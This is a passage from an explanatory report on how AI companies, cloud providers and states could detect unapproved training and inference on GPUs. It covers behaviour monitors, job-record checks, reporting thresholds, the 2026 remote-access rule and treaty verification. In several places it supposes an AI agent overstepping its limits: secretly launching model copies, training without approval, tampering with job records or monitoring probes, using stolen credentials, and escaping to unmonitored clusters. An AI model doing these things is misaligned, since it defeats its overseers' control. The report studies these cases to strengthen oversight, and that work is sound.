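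The system is slow compared with AEGIS. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding a concern. For the most severe alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Tuesday's run would finish in 12.5 minutes on one GPU. OpenAI eventually wants to shut down severe cases automatically, which would need a very low false-positive rate to avoid interrupting legitimate research.

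Later statements treat monitoring as one safeguard among several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* combines it with sandboxes during research and with alignment tests before internal use. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model's alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour and values monitoring mainly for the visibility it provides. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) also uses monitoring during training and internal use to measure how models behave.

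An outside review of a company's safeguards may depend on the company's own account. Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing.

### What classification would add

OpenAI's two August statements describe monitors that examine models and their actions, and neither mentions GPU measurements. Such a monitor can inspect a model only if the company has connected it to that model. If an agent used its own software to start a second copy of a model and the monitor missed the launch, the company would have no reasoning or tool calls from the copy to review, but the GPU running it would still draw power and use memory.

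The simplest way to find such a job is to compare the scheduler's records with GPU utilization, which requires no classifier. If the scheduler lists a GPU as free but its utilization is high, something is running without a record. A classifier could then indicate whether the work is training, inference or mining, which would help the team decide how urgent the problem is.

Classification is more useful when a GPU has an approved inference job but is doing training. The job record and utilization would both look normal, but comparing the record with the classifier's result would reveal the mismatch, even if nobody had noticed the agent start training.

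Job records also make the classifier's flags easier to use. In the earlier example of a cluster where half the work was approved training, fewer than 1 in 500 flagged windows were unapproved training. If the team could use job records to set aside every window of approved training, about 1 in 16 of the remaining flags would be correct, and the rest would be false flags on other permitted work. This assumes that the records are accurate and that no unapproved training ran inside an approved training job.

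| What an agent does | What the company's records could show | What classification adds |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a GPU that the scheduler lists as free | No job for that GPU | The kind of work |
| Trains a model inside an inference job | An approved job, perhaps with an unexpected program or file | A mismatch with the approved kind of work |
| Trains on unapproved data inside a training job | An unexpected file, if the profile is narrow | Nothing |
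| Uses an approved model for its own purpose | Prompts and actions unrelated to the task | Nothing |
| Runs work on another company's machines | The commands and connections it used | Nothing |

An AI company would therefore probably gain more from giving agents their own accounts, linking every job to an approval, and extending its behaviour monitors to all runs than from improving a GPU classifier. After that, classification would be an easy extra check, mainly on its inference GPUs.

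The case for measuring GPUs is stronger if an agent might take over the cluster. The agent could then start jobs without a record, alter existing records, or interfere with AEGIS's probe. The security team could still compare the current on the GPUs' power cables with a copy of the job records stored where the agent could not change it. The comparison might reveal training on a GPU that was supposed to be idle or serving a model, although the team would need other evidence to identify the agent responsible.

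## Cloud reporting rules and international limits on training

A company that monitors its own agents can compare a GPU's activity with its job records. A government usually has no such records and may not know where another country keeps its chips. It could have cloud providers check their customers, or agree with other states to inspect one another's data centres. Researchers have worked out both ideas in some detail, almost always for very large jobs.

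### What a cloud provider already knows

Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. They interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that providers already collect most of the data they would need to meet similar requirements.

| Data | Did providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
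|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Often |
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, probably by working more slowly |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some did | Yes, probably by working more slowly |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Providers cannot normally see it |

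The billing records are the most reliable, because a customer can disguise what its chips are doing but still has to pay for them. They are more useful for estimating a job's size than for identifying its type. A provider estimates size by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours rented and the share of peak speed that jobs typically reach. The result is an upper limit on any single job, since the customer may have divided the chips among several jobs.

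This estimate is rough. Heim and colleagues calculate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. At the 400 trillion operations a second assumed earlier, about 32,000 would be enough. A provider can tolerate a twofold difference when deciding which customers to ignore, but not when a customer is close to a legal limit. Readings of each chip's activity would narrow the range.

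A provider has to look at how the chips are working to identify the type of job, because the same rented cluster could train one large model, train several small ones or answer prompts. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to the outside. Traffic between two machines also suggests that they are working on the same job, even if the provider cannot tell what the job is. A LoRA run on one machine with eight GPUs would show hardly any of these signs.

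Providers promise not to look at customers' code and data unless they have permission, need to maintain the cluster or are under a legal order. Heim and colleagues accept this limit, so they rely on readings about the job instead of its contents. They also propose that providers state in their terms of service what they collect and why. They acknowledge that detailed readings might still expose something about a customer's data. In the experiments described earlier, researchers identified model designs from power readings, which suggests that this risk is real.

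A harder problem is that several leading AI companies own their data centres. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to cover companies that supply their own computing power, which would close a gap. But such a company would be checking itself, so a government would lose the independent check that makes the scheme attractive.

### The reporting rule of 10²⁶ operations

The now-rescinded Executive Order 14110 used several of these ideas. Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the results of safety tests, and the measures they took to protect the model's weights. Cloud providers had to identify foreign customers and report any who trained a model with that much computation. Owners of very large clusters had to report the clusters' existence and location.

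The cluster rule applied to clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. At a third of that speed, such a cluster could complete a reportable run in about five weeks. Heim and colleagues point out that the limit was too high to cover every cluster capable of training a frontier model. They estimate that 60,000 H100s, too few for the rule to apply, could complete a reportable run in 90 days.

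Workload classification played almost no part in this reporting. Domestic developers reported their own training runs, and the order did not say how anyone would check the figures. The European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, has the same weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to confirm how much computing a developer had used or whether it had disclosed every run.

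A limit on single runs also gives developers a reason to divide them. Banks face the same problem, called structuring, when a customer splits a large payment to stay below the amount the bank must report. If a developer split a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations evenly among three cloud providers, each would see only 4 × 10²⁵.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report in a standard form, so that a regulator can add up a developer's computing across providers. They also want providers to measure the rate of computing as well as the total. A developer that moves a run from one provider to the next still needs the full number of chips at each, so each provider can see that the customer is computing fast enough to reach the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a similar proposal in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of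 the limit.

The rate is less informative if several providers work on the run at once, because each supplies only part of the speed. The machines then have to exchange data between providers, which meter that traffic and sometimes charge for it, so a regulator might be able to connect the parts. It would still need to know that the customers at the different providers were the same developer, and it would need cooperation from providers abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also notes that classifiers become less accurate when a run is spread over several providers. The defence against splitting therefore depends more on identifying the customers than on recognizing training.

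### The US rule on remote access to chips

The newest US rule is almost entirely about who the customer is. For years, US export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but did not stop those companies from renting the same chips in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this policy to a 2009 opinion by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which the bureau confirmed in 2014.

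The bureau narrowed the gap on November 19, 2026. Its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.)

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Exporters and data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

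Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule reaches far smaller customers than the 2023 order did.

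The limit also applies to the capacity supplied, regardless of how the customer uses it. It does not distinguish between training models and running them, since BIS gives both as reasons for concern. A data centre can check whether it is within the limit from its contracts and its customers' ownership, without measuring the chips' activity.

One exception depends on what the chips compute. BIS requires no licence for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network, because it considers them less of a threat. A retailer that rented thousands of chips under this exception could use some of them for a language model. A classifier that only separates training from inference could not detect this, because recommender systems involve both, so it would have to recognize the kind of model. Tang and colleagues did this with fairly high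 accuracy on the MIT cluster, but their users had no reason to hide anything.

The rule deals with some forms of splitting. Morrison Foerster reports that an operator must add up capacity across data centres that share resources and balance work as a single system. The rule also covers a data centre that starts to serve such customers after buying its chips. Centres that already serve them have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule does not appear to combine capacity that a customer rents from unrelated operators. To add that up, the government would again need providers to share records.

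### Six ways to verify an agreement between states

An inspector who checks another state cannot rely on billing records, because the state could order its companies to falsify them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists four claims that the inspector needs to verify: the declared models and outputs came from the declared work; those models and outputs have the properties that the agreement requires, such as acceptable results on a safety test; known data centres are not doing undeclared work; and there are no hidden data centres. A cheating state would cheat on whichever claim the inspector checks least well, so strong evidence for three is of limited use without the fourth.

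The report proposes six "layers" of evidence. In its full form, each layer would cover all four claims, so if one layer failed, the others might still reveal a violation.

| Layer | Evidence | Could it reveal a small job? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of the chip's work | Possibly |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Possibly |
| Analog sensors | Power and other physical measurements, with reruns of declared work | Unlikely, because the job could fall within the margin of error |
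| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Unlikely, because few people need to know |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff tell inspectors | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacking | Unlikely, for the same reason |

None of the layers depends mainly on classifying workloads. With analog sensors, for example, inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared work on chips they trust, then use power measurements to estimate how much computing the whole data centre did. If the declared work did not account for the total, they would investigate the rest. This approach suits agreements about particular models or data, where a label such as "training" would not show whether the work was allowed.

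The three layers that rely on people need little new technology and could begin soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. According to the report, states will probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The report covers only uses of thousands of advanced chips over several months, partly because checks on smaller jobs would intrude on ordinary computer owners and require more precise measurements.

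The layers that rely on people work differently against an agent than against a government. A secret government project needs engineers, any of whom might talk. A job started by an agent may have no human accomplice, so interviews with honest staff would reveal nothing. But staff who did notice the job would have less reason to conceal it than staff who had taken part in a secret project.

### An agreement to limit training

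Classification has a much larger role in the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction if companies develop it with current methods. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop developing more capable general-purpose models, possibly for decades, while existing ones stay in use.

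The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of existing models. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Scher and colleagues chose the 16-H100 threshold because that many chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would take two years to reach 10²⁴.

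Existing models are allowed to keep running but training large new ones is prohibited, so inspectors must first determine whether chips are doing inference or training. Scher and colleagues would combine several methods: on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, features built into the chips, declarations by the operator, and reruns of declared work. If the inspectors still cannot be sure, the chips must be switched off.

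The draft also allows inspectors to make training and inference easier to distinguish. With the methods of 2025, large training runs needed much faster connections between chips than inference did. Chips connected by slow cables could therefore still serve models but would be of little use for training a large one. This seems harder to evade than a classifier, because disguising training as inference would not speed up the connections. However, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody replaced the cables, and a new training method might work over slow connections.

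For that reason, the draft would also restrict research on training across scattered machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on the draft, gives decentralized training as an example of research that could endanger the verification system. It adds that limiting computing alone would not limit progress in data and algorithms.

Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that rate continued, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below two within two years, and below one within three, to give the same protection. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which the researchers regard as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

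A classifier cannot enforce a ban on research, so the draft relies on intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers for that. Inspectors would also check that approved medium-sized training runs use only methods from an approved list. They would need to see the code, since two training methods can look much the same in a power trace.

### When inference takes over from training

Limits on training are most useful if models gain most of their capability through training and a monitor can recognize that training when it happens. Both conditions are less true than they used to be.

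In reinforcement learning, a model produces much of its own training data by inference. Suppose a run takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and 60% of them go into generating attempts on separate machines. Even if its classifier labelled every chip correctly, a monitor that counted only training work would report 8 × 10²³ operations, which is below the level at which the draft treaty bans a run.

Models can also become more capable without further training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes systems that try a problem many times, reason for longer, or use tools and memory to carry out long tasks. Others pack much of a large model's ability into one small enough for a home computer. Ansari suggests that a capability that would take 10²⁶ operations of training in a simple design might take only 10²⁴ if the developer uses enough computing for inference. These figures are illustrative, but a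 100-fold reduction would take a model from the reporting level in the 2023 order to the edge of the draft treaty's ban. None of the EU, US and UK rules that Ansari compares imposes obligations based on the amount of computing used for inference.

The main problem with reinforcement learning is counting all the computation in a training run. Some machines still have to compute gradients and update the weights, and a monitor can look for them. If inspectors can also see network traffic, they could link those machines to the ones generating attempts, and a rule could then count the computation on both groups. This would be harder if a developer generated the data long before using it, because the traffic would no longer connect the two stages.

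Capability gained from inference is a more serious problem, because no weights change and a classifier has no training to detect. Scher and colleagues propose stopping training before any model is dangerous to run. They think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research on superintelligence. They did not think the models of August 2025 were clearly capable enough for such work to matter much, but they warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if capabilities advanced before the agreement began. Models have improved greatly since then, so the case for controlling only training is now weaker.

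Ansari would keep limits on training as a first filter and add controls on inference. *Beyond Training* rates 20 such controls on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. For 15 of the 20, the underlying technology is already in commercial use, but even a rating of "currently deployable" does not mean that a control works well enough to enforce a rule. Ansari found none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state running its own models, though they look more useful when applied to a cooperative company.

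*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an earlier paper by Ansari, applies the same scale to methods that measure or control the chips:

- **Billing records:** currently deployable.
- **Workload classification:** currently deployable with cooperative customers, and near-term against customers who try to evade it.
- **Identity checks on customers:** near-term.
- **Power monitoring:** currently deployable for detecting large activity, and near-term for identifying AI work.
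- **Meters that count operations on the chip:** requiring research and development.

The rating for classification rests partly on a misreading. Ansari cites 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, but that figure comes from the MIT recordings, which contained only AI training. Rahman and Tajdari's later study supports the rating better when customers cooperate. It also tests evasion systematically, which Ansari had found no study doing, but its results against white-box disguises make the "near-term" rating look optimistic. The ratings are also largely one person's judgements. For *Beyond Training*, a second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings and agreed exactly on five.

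Ansari's broader finding, that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed, is harder to dispute. These methods include meters in the chips and cryptographic proof of training. The earlier paper cites estimates that meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips.

A government can also avoid the distinction between training and inference by limiting total computing power, as the November 2026 rule does. Such a rule does not become outdated when capability moves from training to inference. But it also affects harmless work, so BIS had to exempt recommender systems, and that exemption brings back the need to check what the chips are doing.

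### If an agent starts the work

All these schemes place duties on a party that a government can fine, deny a licence or sanction, so cloud rules apply to companies and treaties apply to states. Heim and colleagues want records to connect computing power to "real-world actors", but when an agent uses its employer's account, the provider's records identify only the employer.

If Tuesday's unapproved LoRA run used rented GPUs, the provider would see a customer it had already identified using chips that the customer had paid for. The run's 3 × 10¹⁷ operations are about 1/30,000 of 10²², the lowest training limit in any of these schemes. Eight GPUs would have to train continuously for about 36 days to reach that limit. The November 2026 rule would not be relevant either, because the run would not change the customer's headquarters or rented capacity.

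An agent with money or a stolen password might use a cloud account its employer doesn't know about. Heim and colleagues propose rigorous identity checks only for customers who want enough hardware to train a frontier model, so someone renting a single GPU would face much lighter ones. With a stolen password, the agent would appear to be the account's owner. The provider's records of login times, internet addresses and chip-hours, or an unexpected bill, could still help investigators reconstruct what happened.

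The draft treaty would make it harder for an agent to use many chips unnoticed, since it would put every cluster larger than 16 H100s under inspection. But 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a model with around 500 billion weights at two bytes each. An agent that copied such a model to an unmonitored cluster of that size would escape the treaty's routine checks on chip use.

Inspectors would be most likely to notice an agent that trained a model in a facility declared for inference only. Even a run far below 10²² operations would differ from the declared work, and a signature check like Kimpson's might flag it within seconds. But the measurements would look the same whether an agent or the government had started the run. A state caught training in secret could blame an agent, and inspectors might not believe a state whose agent really had gone rogue. To determine who started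 the run, inspectors would need the company's job records and the agent's activity logs, which would come from the party under suspicion.
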